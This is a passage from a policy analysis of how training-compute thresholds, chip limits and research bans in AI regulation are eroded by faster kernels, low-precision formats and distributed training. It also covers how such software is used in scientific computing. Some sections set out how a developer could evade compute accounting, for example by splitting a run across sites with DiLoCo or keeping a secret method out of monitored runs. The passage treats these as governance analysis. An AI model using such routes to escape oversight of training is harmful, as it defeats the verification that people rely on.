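| 8-bit numbers, 40% utilization | 35 million | $69 million | $95 million |

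At $2 an hour, better kernels alone would have taken the model outside both laws, even though the model and the number of operations stayed the same. At $2.74, one rental index's price in October 2026, better kernels wouldn't have been enough, but the smaller format would have been.

SB 1047 would also have made the dollar threshold hard to correct. According to the law blog Inside Global Tech, a state agency could have changed the threshold in operations from 2027, but not the one in dollars, which would have risen with inflation. Meanwhile, engineers and chipmakers would have been lowering the cost of each operation.

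New York's legislators have since dropped the cost tests. The amended act applies its heaviest duties to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). A faster kernel can't take a large company below that threshold, but a small company with an equally capable model escapes the heaviest duties. The amendment also removed a provision for distilled models, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The original act had covered models distilled from frontier models if the computing cost more than $5 million. That provision was meant to cover capability that an operation count misses, but more efficient computing could bring a model under its dollar threshold, as with the main cost test.

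### Chip-hours and energy

A cap in chip-hours doesn't depend on rental prices, but better utilization and smaller number formats both erode it. It also has to distinguish between types of chip, since a B300 can do more training in an hour than an H100.

Inspectors may end up enforcing even a cap on operations by counting chip-hours. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a method called compute accounting. A data centre keeps a register of what its chips have done, and inspectors check the entries, for example by rerunning parts of the declared work. The data centre then has to show that its unexplained chip-hours are too few for a prohibited run.

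The number of chip-hours inspectors can safely leave unaccounted for depends on the best software a cheater might have. At the H100's 8-bit peak, a run of 10²⁴ operations takes about 281,000 chip-hours at 50% utilization and 187,000 at 75%. With FP4 on newer chips of the same total rated capacity, it takes the equivalent of 94,000 H100-hours at 75% utilization. A facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents provides that many in about nine and a half hours, so its inspectors would have to account for roughly 99.9% of the year's chip-hours to rule out one such run. Systems engineering therefore makes the cap harder to verify, even though it doesn't let anyone legally do more training.

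An energy cap works much like a chip-hour cap, but better utilization brings a smaller gain. Chips waiting for data still draw power, though less than busy ones. If new kernels raise utilization from 40% to 60% and power consumption rises by 20%, the developer gets 1.5 / 1.2 = 1.25 times as many operations from the same energy. An energy cap would also allow more operations as chips became more efficient and, if it covered the whole building, as cooling improved, though neither is a change in training methods.

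### The limit on unmonitored chips

Scher and colleagues set the MIRI draft's limit of 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities so that a prohibited run on so few chips would take too long to be practical.

To compare chips, they use a formula for "total processing performance", or TPP:

TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-accumulates per second × bits per input

The formula includes a factor of 2 because a multiply-accumulate is one multiplication followed by one addition. An H100 performs 495 trillion multiply-accumulates per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 495 × 16 = 15,840. It performs twice as many on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is the same, 2 × 990 × 8 = 15,840. The formula excludes the doubled speeds that chipmakers quote for matrices with many zeros.

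If a threshold doesn't specify the bit length, a chip's capacity depends on which number format the regulator uses. SB 1047 had this problem because it defined a computing cluster as machines with a theoretical maximum of at least 10²⁰ integer or floating-point operations per second. Reaching that threshold takes about 100,000 H100s at 16 bits, but about 50,000 at 8 bits.

The TPP formula gives the same figure at every precision as long as a chip's speed doubles each time the bit length halves. Some newer chips don't follow this pattern. If a chip performed 4-bit operations at six times its 16-bit rate instead of four times, its TPP would be 1.5 times as high by the 4-bit figure as by the 16-bit one. Scher and colleagues don't specify which figure to use. The highest would be the safest for a regulator.

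A consistent measure of hardware still doesn't measure how much training the hardware can do. At 8 bits, 16 H100s have a combined peak of about 3.17 × 10¹⁶ operations per second. At 50% utilization they perform 1.58 × 10¹⁶, so 10²⁴ operations take 6.3 × 10⁷ seconds, or two years. That is the figure Scher and colleagues give, and they call their assumptions "realistic but optimistic". Other assumptions give quite different times for the same rated capacity:

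| Format | Utilization | Time for 10²² operations | Time for 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 50% | 14.6 days | 4 years |
| FP8 | 50% | 7.3 days | 2 years |
| FP8 | 75% | 4.9 days | 16 months |
| FP4 | 50% | 3.7 days | 1 year |
| FP4 | 75% | 2.4 days | 8 months |

The FP4 rows require newer chips because the H100 has no 4-bit arithmetic units. Seven B300s would just fit under the limit if measured by their 16-bit speed. Utilization of 75% would be exceptional in a large run, but chips in a cluster this small spend much less time exchanging data.

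A run above 10²⁴ operations would be illegal in all five rows, but the rows differ in how long a violator would have to keep it secret and how attractive it would be to try. Few developers would start a two-year run, since their methods might be out of date before it finished, while an eight-month run is more tempting.

Splitting a training run across sites can also weaken the limit. Under the draft, chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they share a network to work on the same task. Ten groups of 16 H100s in different cities could together perform 10²⁴ operations in 73 days at 8 bits and 50% utilization. They would count as one illegal cluster, but inspectors would have to discover the connection. Methods such as DiLoCo, in which copies of a model exchange data only occasionally, make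 the connection harder to discover. These methods could also undermine another proposal that Scher and Thiergart discuss, to restrict the data links into and out of a group of chips so that it can run models but can't efficiently join a large training run.

Regulators could set the chip limit low enough from the start to account for most future systems engineering. At 100% utilization in FP4, 16 H100-equivalents would need six months for 10²⁴ operations. A limit of 4 H100-equivalents would bring this back to two years, and no ordinary kernel could shorten it further, though a practical fast matrix multiplication or a format below 4 bits could. However, many more owners would have to declare their chips. Scher and colleagues say the limit might have to fall to 8 H100-equivalents, but they chose 16 partly because smaller clusters are increasingly hard to find.

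### Capability

Efficiency gains would not erode a cap on measured capability, because a developer who trained more efficiently would reach the cap sooner. But cheaper training would let more developers reach it.

Scher and colleagues would prefer this kind of limit, but they rejected it because they want to stop a dangerous model before it exists, and nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it. Scher and Thiergart add that the science of testing models is still at an early stage, so tests may miss some abilities even in a finished model.

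Capability can still serve as a second check. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors could examine copies of a model during a monitored run and order a pause if they found worrying abilities. The European Commission's power to designate models below 10²⁵ operations has a similar purpose. In both cases, the operation count determines which models officials look at first, so a developer whose efficient model stays below the monitoring threshold may escape attention.

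### Moving the threshold

A regulator can respond to better learning methods by lowering a cap on operations. To hold capability constant, the cap has to fall as fast as F does:

new cap = old cap / operation-efficiency gain

Scher and colleagues point out that a hardware limit has to fall at the same rate as F. If F fell threefold each year, a limit of 16 H100-equivalents would fall to about 5 after one year and less than 1 after three. That is before allowing for better utilization or smaller number formats.

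The draft agreement lets the head of its technical body change the thresholds immediately if waiting would be a security risk. The change expires after 30 days unless the executive council approves it, and the two founding members, the United States and China, can each veto that approval.

The two governments would then have to agree on how much progress there had been. Published estimates are of limited help, because Epoch AI's range alone runs from a twofold to a fiftyfold fall in F each year. Starting from 10²⁴, this is where the cap would have to be two years later:

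| Yearly fall in F | Cap after two years |
|---|---|
| 2-fold | 2.5 × 10²³ |
| 3-fold | 1.1 × 10²³ |
| 10-fold | 10²² |
| 50-fold | 4 × 10²⁰ |

The highest of these caps is 625 times the lowest. Sixteen H100s running at 8 bits and 50% utilization could complete a prohibited run of 4 × 10²⁰ operations in about seven hours.

The regulator would also have to choose a task, a baseline and a scale for the measurement. Past rates would be a poor guide once a research ban was in force, because the ban is supposed to slow progress. Scher and colleagues expect that monitoring training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would keep the authorities "(somewhat) up to date", but a developer with a secret method would have a strong reason not to use it in a monitored run.

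Regulators could instead measure progress themselves by finding, each year, the fewest operations needed to reach a fixed loss. To do this well, they would have to look for better learning methods, which is the research they want to prevent, and they would have to keep the results secret. If the research ban worked perfectly, F would stay the same and none of this would be necessary. The more research escapes the ban, the more adjustment is needed, but this is the research regulators are least able to see.

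Political pressure can push thresholds upwards. The journalist Luca Bertuzzi reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025) that France and Germany wanted the European Union to raise its threshold to reduce the burden on their companies. The Commission can change the threshold without new legislation, and a review was among its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that the Commission had not committed to a change by April 2026, although observers expected tens of models to pass 10²⁵ operations within months.

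A threshold meant to pick out the few most advanced models should rise as companies train larger ones, while one meant to mark a fixed level of danger should fall as learning methods improve. California's legislators left the choice open in SB 53, which requires the state's Department of Technology to assess the definition of a frontier model by 1 January 2027. They acknowledged that models behind the frontier might also pose catastrophic risks.

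## What draft definitions of restricted research say about this engineering

A cap on operations doesn't stop anyone from writing a faster kernel. If the cap comes with a research ban, whether an engineer's work is legal depends on how the ban defines restricted research. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has published two drafts of such a ban, and the same work could be legal under one and illegal under the other.

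The first definition is in *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website for the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. The second is in the draft international agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025. The agreement reuses much of the treaty's wording, so their differences are easy to find.

### The clauses side by side

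In the treaty, *Article VIII* contains the research restrictions. The agreement's research clause has the same number.

| Subject | Book's treaty | MIRI's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| General limit | None beyond the listed kinds of research | "only research that would materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence) or undermine verification |
| Training methods | Any improvement in capabilities or in "the efficiency of AI development, deployment, or use" | Improvements that "significantly" raise capabilities or "dramatically reduce the computational resources required" |
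| Distributed training | All methods, plus any method optimized for consumer hardware | Methods that would enable ASI outside monitored facilities, or that aim to evade the training thresholds |
| AI chips | Better fabrication and more efficient designs | The same |
| Specialized applications | No exemption in the research clause | Permitted if they don't advance general abilities towards ASI |

The treaty's clause on training methods sets no unit for efficiency and no minimum gain, so a kernel that saves 1% of the chip-hours or 1% of the electricity in a training run improves the efficiency of AI development. This is the broad meaning of algorithmic progress, and it also extends to the cost of running finished models.

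Scher and colleagues want their restrictions to be "as narrow as possible", so that people can still build safe AI for particular uses. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement repeats the phrase about dramatically reducing computational resources. Whether the phrase covers systems engineering depends on which resources it refers to and how large a reduction counts as dramatic.

### Which resources, and how dramatic a reduction

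"Computational resources" could mean operations, chip-hours or even memory.

The notes to the agreement give good evidence that it measures algorithmic progress in operations. Scher and colleagues explain that a research ban has to stop capabilities from advancing "even when holding the amount of training FLOP constant". Better learning methods fit this description, but faster kernels don't. The rates they cite, a threefold fall each year and a factor of 7.2 for the transformer, are also reductions in operations. In their notes on the training limits, they use "computational resources" for the quantity that the operation thresholds restrict.

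But the sentence after the one about constant FLOP extends the ban much further, to "all research that might make AIs more efficient to train", which includes research on faster kernels. Scher and colleagues also worry that dangerous AI would be much harder to prevent if people could train it on a small number of chips. Halving the chip-hours a training run needs lets half as many chips finish it in the same time, whether the saving comes from fewer operations (F) or higher utilization (U).

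The word "dramatically" might matter more than the unit. The clause gives no number, but Scher and colleagues' argument for restricting research includes two possible comparisons. They call the threefold yearly fall "the fast grind of algorithmic progress" and give the transformer as an example of much faster progress.

Few single improvements in systems engineering would reach even a factor of 3. FlashAttention's gain over NVIDIA's well-tuned code was a factor of 1.7, and the fastest FP4 recipe in Hu's comparison gained a factor of about 2. But the choice of baseline can determine whether an improvement reaches 3, since FlashAttention's gain over the Hugging Face code was 3.5.

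A high bar would also allow much of the research that the ban is meant to stop. Suppose researchers find one improvement a month, and each makes training 10% more efficient, measured in operations. Each gain is small, but together they multiply to a factor of 3.1 in a year. A regulator could avoid this by judging improvements together, but gains from kernels and number formats also compound. If efficiency were measured in chip-hours, a few of those combined could reach the bar too.

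### A definition that names parallelism

The treaty's clause covers improvements to "methods used to create frontier models", which Article II defines as "the broad set of methods used in AI development". The examples include architectures, optimizers, tokenizers, data curation and generation, training algorithms and "parallelism strategies". Kernels, compilers and number formats aren't among them, but the list is explicitly open-ended.

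Unlike the other examples, which usually affect what a model learns, many parallelism strategies affect only how long training takes. The inclusion of parallelism suggests that the drafters did not want to limit the term to learning methods. Because the list is open and the general description is broad, the absence of other kinds of systems engineering is only weak evidence that the drafters meant to exclude them.

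The definition excludes methods that leave a trained model's parameters unchanged, such as prompting. This exclusion seems to cover a kernel that developers use only to run finished models, even though the research clause mentions the efficiency of deployment and use. But in reinforcement learning, the model generates the answers it trains on, often with the same kernels that developers use to serve customers, so those kernels can also count as a method for creating models.

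Scher and colleagues define the same term in the same words, but their research clause refers instead to "methods for training general-purpose AI systems", which their list of definitions omits. The mention of parallelism therefore has a direct effect in the treaty but not in the agreement's research clause.

### Between learning methods and chip design

MIRI justifies the research restrictions on the grounds that advances in algorithms and hardware both make a dangerous AI easier to train. In the cost identity, algorithmic advances correspond to F and hardware advances to P, the chip's peak rate, but utilization fits neither category well.

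This may leave a gap in the agreement, which restricts the design of more efficient AI chips even when the gain is small. If "computational resources" means operations, a company could not design a chip that was 5% faster, but it could write software that got 50% more useful work out of its existing chips.

Chip design and software can solve the same problem, such as the slow exponentials that limit the speed of attention on NVIDIA's B200. Either draft would restrict the faster exponential units in the next generation, Rubin, as chip design, but nothing in the agreement clearly restricts FlashAttention-4, which reduces the bottleneck in software. Number formats raise the same difficulty, because adding 4-bit arithmetic units to a chip is chip design but working out how to train a model with them is not.

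The reason Scher and colleagues give for restricting chips is that more efficient chips make a data centre easier to conceal, because it needs less electricity for the same performance. This reason would apply to software too, since better kernels would let a secret project do the same training with fewer chips.

The Coalition Technical Body, the agency that would administer the agreement, might be able to close the gap without a new clause. The agreement introduces its list of restricted research with the word "includes", so the list may not be complete. The body could argue that work on kernels belongs on the list because faster training undermines verification.

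Both drafts also let their agencies limit how monitored chips operate. The agencies could restrict memory bandwidth or the links between chips, to prevent training while allowing finished models to run. They could also restrict numerical precision, to tell AI work from other computing. If FP4 and FP8 were unavailable at monitored facilities, a low-precision training recipe would be useless there even if the research behind it was legal. But a limit on memory bandwidth could give regulators a reason to restrict kernels, because a chip with limited bandwidth could do more training with FlashAttention than without it.

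### The whitelist for monitored runs

The agreement also controls new methods by limiting training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations to techniques on an "AI Technique Whitelist", which the technical body maintains. The developer must hand over all the training code and data before the run begins. Inspectors from the United States and China then check the code at the facility, and both must approve the run in writing. The book's treaty has no whitelist, and a developer may go ahead if the agency neither replies nor asks for more time within 30 days.

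A kernel is legal to develop unless the research clause covers it, but if it counts as a technique, nobody may use it in a monitored run until it is on the whitelist. Scher and colleagues add that a novel method in the code would be evidence that someone had done restricted research.

The draft definitions don't specify how detailed the list would be. If it contains "attention", any kernel that computes attention might qualify. If it names particular programs, each new version needs approval, and a compiler that automatically generates and times hundreds of kernels could break the rule without anyone intending it. Listing mathematical functions would avoid this problem, but the inspectors would then have to decide how much numerical difference to tolerate. The body can approve a set of small modifications in advance, which might be enough for a bug fix during a run.

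The list would affect number formats more than kernels. An engineer can time a kernel on a single chip using far fewer than 10²² operations. FP4 recipes need longer tests, and the all-FP4 model that Agrusa and colleagues trained diverged only after passing that threshold. Under the agreement, researchers would need a monitored run to discover such a failure, but they couldn't use the recipe in one until it was on the list. The technical body would therefore have to approve an unproven recipe or grant an exception.

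### Controlled and Banned research

In both drafts, a Research Controls division sorts restricted research into two classes. Controlled research may continue, but governments must monitor it and make it available to the division for review. Nobody may carry out Banned research, and countries must not assist it by funding, teaching or publishing it. Neither draft gives criteria for choosing between the classes. An engineer whose kernel is "covered" might therefore have to show her work to a regulator, or might have to stop.

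Researchers and companies can ask the division to clarify the boundaries or change them. The agency head's emergency power to change thresholds for 30 days also extends to what counts as restricted research. After that, the drafts differ in who has to agree:

| | Book's treaty | MIRI's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Council | 15 members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council | Initially the United States and China |
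| Vote needed to keep a change | A majority, if consensus fails within 24 hours | Consensus |

Under the treaty, a majority could add kernels to the restricted list over American or Chinese objections, but either country could block the change under the agreement. The agreement is also slightly inconsistent about the body's ordinary powers. Its research clause lets the body modify the definition of restricted research through the procedure in Article III, but Article III omits that clause from the list of articles for which the body proposes technical changes. The treaty's version of the list includes it.

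Governments could still monitor people whose work falls outside the definition. Under both drafts, governments would keep in contact with people in areas "adjacent to Restricted Research", and officials could interview them, monitor their employment and place auditors in high-risk organizations. The treaty would also let officials track their whereabouts. An engineer who writes training kernels at an AI company would almost certainly count as adjacent.

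### Six cases

The table applies the research clauses as written, without any later changes by the agencies.

| Work | Book's treaty | Deciding words | MIRI's agreement | Deciding words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention kernel | Covered | "efficiency of AI development" | Unclear | "computational resources", "dramatically" |
| Compiler pass that merges simple steps | Covered | "efficiency of AI development" | Not covered | "dramatically" |
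| FP4 training recipe | Covered | "efficiency of AI development" | Unclear | "computational resources", "dramatically" |
| Synchronous pipeline schedule | Covered | "parallelism strategies" | Not covered | "dramatically", "outside of monitored facilities" |
| Local-update training, such as DiLoCo | Covered | "Distributed or decentralized training methods" | Covered | "outside of monitored facilities" |
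| Faster matrix algorithm | Unclear | "methods used to create frontier models" | Unclear | "dramatically" |

Whether the agreement's clause covers FlashAttention, an attention kernel, depends partly on which resource is measured. FlashAttention doesn't reduce the number of operations. It cuts chip-hours by a factor of 1.7, which may not be dramatic. But if memory counts as a computational resource, the saving for long inputs is very large. The clause also covers methods that "significantly increase model capabilities", and someone could argue that FlashAttention did this by making longer inputs practical.

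A compiler pass that merges three simple steps can make those steps three times as fast, but they are a small part of a training run. The effect on the whole run would be far from dramatic, however it is measured.

A good FP4 training recipe might halve the chip-hours while slightly raising the number of operations. It wouldn't count as a method for evading the agreement's thresholds, because a 4-bit operation counts in full towards them. The treaty would restrict a recipe designed for gaming cards on two grounds, because it separately covers methods optimized for consumer hardware.

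The treaty names parallelism, and a synchronous pipeline schedule is also "distributed" in the ordinary sense because it spreads training over many chips. Under the agreement, a distributed method is restricted only if it would enable ASI development outside monitored facilities or is designed to evade the thresholds. A synchronous schedule is of little use to a secret project with chips scattered across sites, because it needs fast links between them. In the earlier example with 8 stages and 24 micro-batches, removing all the idle time would make training only 1.3 times as fast.

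**Local-update training.** The agreement covers DiLoCo, whether it raises or lowers F, because a secret project could use it to train a model on scattered chips outside monitored facilities. The agreement also presumes that any unauthorized AI development above the training limits aims at ASI, so its authorities wouldn't have to prove that a particular secret run could have produced ASI.

The treaty would cover a kernel that made Strassen's algorithm practical in training, but a theorem about matrices is not obviously a method for creating AI models. One round of Strassen's method saves at most an eighth of the operations, which is not a dramatic reduction. The newer method, with an exponent of 9/4, is harder to judge. For matrices with 4,096 rows, n^2.25 is 512 times smaller than n³, which is a dramatic reduction, but a large constant factor could cancel it.

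### The Sanders and Casar bill

US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill in September 2026 that would ban AI systems based on what they can do. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would also pause "advanced AI development" until a new federal agency had written safety rules.

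The bill proposed by Casar and Sanders would require companies to submit plans before developing a system and get approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). It would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to deceive people or to modify their own functions. The ban on self-modification might apply to an AI system that rewrites its own kernels.

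Definitions based on ability also have boundary problems. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that, by the sponsors' account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban.

A kernel is not an AI system, so the ban on superintelligence doesn't apply to it directly, but the pause on "advanced AI development" might. An engineer could keep improving the software for the most capable models if that phrase means only training them, but would have to stop if it means all work that contributes to them. The sponsors' summary defines neither the phrase nor any category of restricted research. Violations could bring up to 20 years in prison in some cases, as Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*.

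Systems engineering could also affect which models the bill bans. Sanders and Casar include any system that "can easily be modified" to reach human-level abilities. Ease of modification depends partly on the cost of extra training, which better kernels and smaller number formats lower. A model that was legal when released might later meet the definition because engineers elsewhere had made further training cheaper.

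## Uses of kernel, compiler and numerical research outside machine learning

A rule against faster AI software would also affect people outside AI, because scientists and AI developers share many libraries, compilers and chips. A regulator could hardly separate the AI uses of the most general engineering from its other uses. Some more specialized work, such as attention kernels, is useful almost only for neural networks.

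### One routine and its users

GEMM, short for general matrix multiplication, takes matrices A, B and D and computes C = AB + D. It belongs to BLAS (Basic Linear Algebra Subprograms), a set of standard routines that dates from the 1970s. The standard specifies each routine's name, inputs and result, but not how a computer does the arithmetic. DGEMM is the version for 64-bit double-precision numbers, or FP64, the traditional choice in science.

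Each chipmaker writes its own fast version of GEMM, the standard routine for multiplying matrices. NVIDIA's is in the cuBLAS library, AMD's in rocBLAS and Intel's in oneMKL. When a vendor improves its GEMM, every program that calls it gets faster without being changed.

Programs outside machine learning also use GEMM, the standard routine for multiplying dense matrices. One is ecTrans, which the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts uses to convert data between a grid and a set of waves. Another is Quantum Espresso, which calculates the properties of materials. NVIDIA's *Unlocking Tensor Core Performance with Floating Point Emulation in cuBLAS* reports results for both. Engineers who simulate bridges or engines often use solvers that break a huge, mostly empty matrix into small dense blocks and pass those to GEMM. Transformers use GEMM for nearly all their arithmetic, usually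 on numbers of 16 bits or fewer.

Many scientific programs hardly use DGEMM (double-precision matrix multiplication), however. In *FP64 Performance and the Limits of Ozaki Emulation on HPC Systems*, Świrydowicz, Malaya and colleagues (2026) profiled eleven scientific applications and benchmarks and found that DGEMM was the dominant kernel in only one. That one is presumably a version of Linpack, a benchmark that consists mostly of DGEMM. LAMMPS, a molecular dynamics program, spends its time computing the forces between nearby atoms. Programs like it also depend on kernel research, but on research into different kernels.

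### One compiler and its users

LLVM, a compiler framework that began at the University of Illinois in 2000, is also widely used outside machine learning. A front end translates source code into LLVM's common intermediate code. LLVM optimizes that code, and a back end turns it into instructions for a particular chip. Clang (for C and C++), Rust, Swift and Julia work this way, and NVIDIA, AMD and Intel built their GPU compilers on LLVM. MLIR, which Google introduced in 2019 and which is now part of the LLVM project, adds higher-level descriptions called dialects. There are dialects for Fortran programs, neural-network layers and circuit designs.

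When a weather model written in Fortran and an attention kernel written in Triton are compiled for an AMD GPU, each starts in its own MLIR dialect, and both then become LLVM code. The same back end chooses the instructions for both and decides which values to keep in registers, the chip's fastest storage. An engineer who improves that decision may speed up both programs without working on either.

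| Layer | Shared with other computing | Mostly specific to neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix libraries | GEMM, including 8-bit versions | GEMM for block-scaled FP4 |
| Other kernels | Fourier transforms, sparse solvers | Attention, routing tokens to experts |
| Compilers | LLVM's optimizations and back ends, MLIR's loop and memory tools | Dialects for network layers |
| Work across many chips | Overlapping data transfers with arithmetic | Pipeline schedules for the backward pass, DiLoCo |

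The boundary between techniques used only in machine learning and those also used elsewhere moves as scientists adopt techniques from AI. In *Mixed-Precision Computing for Scientific Discovery*, Agullo, Anzt and colleagues (2026) say that formats with a shared scale for each block of numbers are widespread in AI but still niche in science. They also want compilers that can automatically identify where a scientific program could safely use lower precision.

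### Solving cheaply, then correcting the error

Mixed-precision iterative refinement lets scientists use fast, coarse arithmetic and still get an accurate answer. Suppose they have to solve N equations with N unknowns, written Ax = b. The expensive step is to factorize A, which means splitting it into two triangular matrices that make the equations easy to solve. This takes about (2/3)N³ operations. The method does that step in low precision and then repairs the answer:

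1. Factorize A in low precision and use the factors to find a rough solution x.
2. Compute the remaining error, r = b − Ax, in double precision.
3. Use the same rough factors to solve Ad = r.
4. Replace x with x + d, and go back to step 2 until r is small enough.

Take the equations 2x + y = 1 and x + 2y = 0, whose solution is x = 2/3 and y = −1/3. For a system this small, we can use the inverse of the matrix instead of factors. The exact inverse has entries of 2/3 and −1/3, but suppose the chip keeps only one decimal place and stores 0.7 and −0.3. The first answer is then x = 0.7 and y = −0.3. Putting these values into the equations leaves an error of −0.1 in each. Multiplying the errors by the rough inverse gives a correction of −0.04 to both unknowns, and so on:

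| Corrections so far | x | y | Error left in each equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7 | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| 1 | 0.66 | −0.34 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.668 | −0.332 | −0.004 |
| 3 | 0.6664 | −0.3336 | 0.0008 |

The approximate inverse does not improve, but each pass cuts the error to a fifth of its previous size. The method can fail if A is so sensitive to rounding that the rough factors are nearly useless.

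Each correction pass takes about 4N² operations, so for large systems the corrections add little to the total computation. Supercomputing centres measure this kind of work with the HPL-MxP benchmark. *HPL and HPL-MxP at Exascale on Aurora* (Goto, Ibeid and colleagues, 2026) reports that Aurora, a supercomputer at Argonne National Laboratory, ran at 11.64 × 10¹⁸ operations per second on HPL-MxP, compared with 1.012 × 10¹⁸ on the double-precision version. The linear system had 57.7 million unknowns, and Aurora's GPUs factorized it with BF16 kernels. El Capitan, another American supercomputer, scored 16.7 × 10¹⁸ on HPL-MxP and 1.742 × 10¹⁸ on the double-precision version, according to HotHardware's *AMD-Powered El Capitan Supercomputer Rips 17.41 PetaFLOPS To Stay #1 Globally*.

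These tenfold gains come from a benchmark. The mixed-precision version skips the row swaps that protect ordinary solvers from rounding errors, and many real problems need those swaps.

### Double precision from 8-bit multiplications

The Ozaki scheme does the whole matrix multiplication in low precision and still produces a double-precision result. It works like long multiplication. *DGEMM without FP64 Arithmetic* (2025) describes it as splitting one matrix multiplication into several, each computed without rounding error, then adding up the results.

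Suppose the hardware can multiply only single digits and we want 47 × 36 + 52 × 21, one entry of a matrix product. We split each number into tens and units:

- tens with tens: 4 × 3 + 5 × 2 = 22, worth 2,200
- tens with units: 4 × 6 + 5 × 1 = 29, worth 290
- units with tens: 7 × 3 + 2 × 2 = 25, worth 250
- units with units: 7 × 6 + 2 × 1 = 44

The total of 2,784 is exact. For double precision, the scheme needs seven or eight 8-bit slices of each matrix if the numbers vary widely in size. Eight slices require 36 multiplications, even after leaving out the pairs too small to matter.

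A newer version, Ozaki II, uses remainders instead of digits. Dividing the four numbers by 15 leaves remainders of 2, 6, 7 and 6, and 2 × 6 + 7 × 6 = 54, which leaves a remainder of 9 when divided by 15. The same calculation gives 0 with 16 and 13 with 17. The only whole number below 15 × 16 × 17 = 4,080 that leaves remainders of 9, 0 and 13 is 2,784. Each divisor requires one multiplication, and reaching double precision with 8-bit integers takes 15 or 16.

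Sixteen multiplications can be faster than one because AI chips are so lopsided. NVIDIA's B200 has a peak of 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second but only 40 trillion in FP64, a ratio of about 112. Sixteen multiplications would leave a sevenfold gain if splitting and reassembling the numbers took no time. Świrydowicz and colleagues measured about half of that, and only for large matrices:

| GPU and method | Speed-up, 1,024 rows | Speed-up, 16,384 rows | Native FP64, trillion per second | Emulated, trillion per second |
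|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD MI355X, 8-bit integers | 0.17 | 1.79 | 69 | 124 |
| NVIDIA B200, 8-bit integers | 0.29 | 3.65 | 36 | 131 |
| NVIDIA GB300, 8-bit integers | 3.07 | 8.05 | 1.1 | 8.9 |
| NVIDIA GB300, FP8 | 4.41 | 57.84 | 1.1 | 64 |

The last two columns are for 16,384 rows. The 58-fold speed-up on the GB300 mostly reflects how little double-precision hardware NVIDIA left on that chip, since its emulated speed is still below that of the native units on AMD's MI355X. Emulation also needs a lot of memory. With 40,960 rows, the 16-divisor method raises memory use from 37.5 gigabytes for the matrices alone to about 120 gigabytes.

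In most accuracy tests, the emulated results closely matched native ones. Świrydowicz and colleagues then multiplied the columns of one matrix by powers of two and divided the matching rows of the other by the same powers, which leaves the true product unchanged. Native FP64 gave the same answer, but emulation lost accuracy, and its errors became very large when the powers covered a wide enough range. NVIDIA's library guards against this by checking the inputs first and switching to the native units if emulation would be unsafe or slower.

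NVIDIA added FP64 emulation to cuBLAS in October 2025. NVIDIA reports that Quantum Espresso ran 1.5 times as fast on one of its workstation-class chips, and nearly three times as fast with fewer bits, while the results still agreed to 12 significant digits. A related method, which builds 32-bit products out of BF16 ones, made ecTrans's matrix multiplications 2.4 times as fast. NVIDIA's *GEMM-based Emulation in cuEST* describes a quantum chemistry library that uses 8-bit units in the same way. Argonne National Laboratory is testing the cuBLAS version independently, and its *Evaluating FP64 and FP32 Emulation* mentions speed-ups of up to 13.2 times for DGEMM but warns of hidden drawbacks that depend on the data.

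Emulation may soon be on by default. In a talk for NVIDIA, Bayraktar (2025) said that programmers would have to turn it on at first, but that after enough experience the company would have it on unless they turned it off. A scientist could then be using AI hardware at low precision without knowing it.

Experts disagree about how far this will go. Matsuoka, who directs the computational science centre at the Japanese research institute RIKEN, argues in *FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)* (2026) that FP8 units could do most of the multiplication in a wide range of scientific programs. He notes that NVIDIA's Rubin delivers about 33 trillion native FP64 operations per second and about 200 trillion emulated ones. He also notes that the US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission has named Ozaki emulation as its fallback for accurate science on AI chips. His argument relies on keeping the intermediate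 remainders in on-chip memory, much as FlashAttention does with attention scores. He concedes that large three-dimensional Fourier transforms would still run much slower than the memory allows.

Świrydowicz and colleagues estimate that FP64 emulation suits under 10% of scientific computing. Their sample of eleven programs is small, and they work for AMD, which is preparing a chip with strong native FP64. But they measured real programs, while much of Matsuoka's case rests on a model of what software could achieve. Both sides agree that emulation works for large dense matrix multiplications.

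### Recognizing AI by its number formats

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement would let inspectors limit the precision of monitored chips "in order to differentiate AI from non-AI workloads". This approach made more sense when scientific computing used 64-bit numbers and AI used 16-bit or smaller ones.

Low precision is no longer a reliable sign of AI. Aurora's benchmark run lasted about three hours and took about 1.3 × 10²³ operations by the usual formula, most of them in reduced precision. An AI training run of that size would need approval under the draft. An inspector who saw only the number format and the amount of work could confuse the two kinds of run.

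Inspectors could instead turn off the low-precision units at sites that claim to do only science. This wouldn't make AI training impossible, since a network can also learn in FP64, but it would make training slower. Suppose a site has 10,000 GPUs and trains at half the speed of a large matrix multiplication, using peak speed for FP8 and the measured speeds above for double precision. A run of 10²⁴ operations, the draft's limit, would take:

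| What inspectors allow | B200 | GB300 |
|---|---|---|
| FP8 | 12 hours | 11 hours |
| Double precision, native or emulated | 18 days | 36 days |
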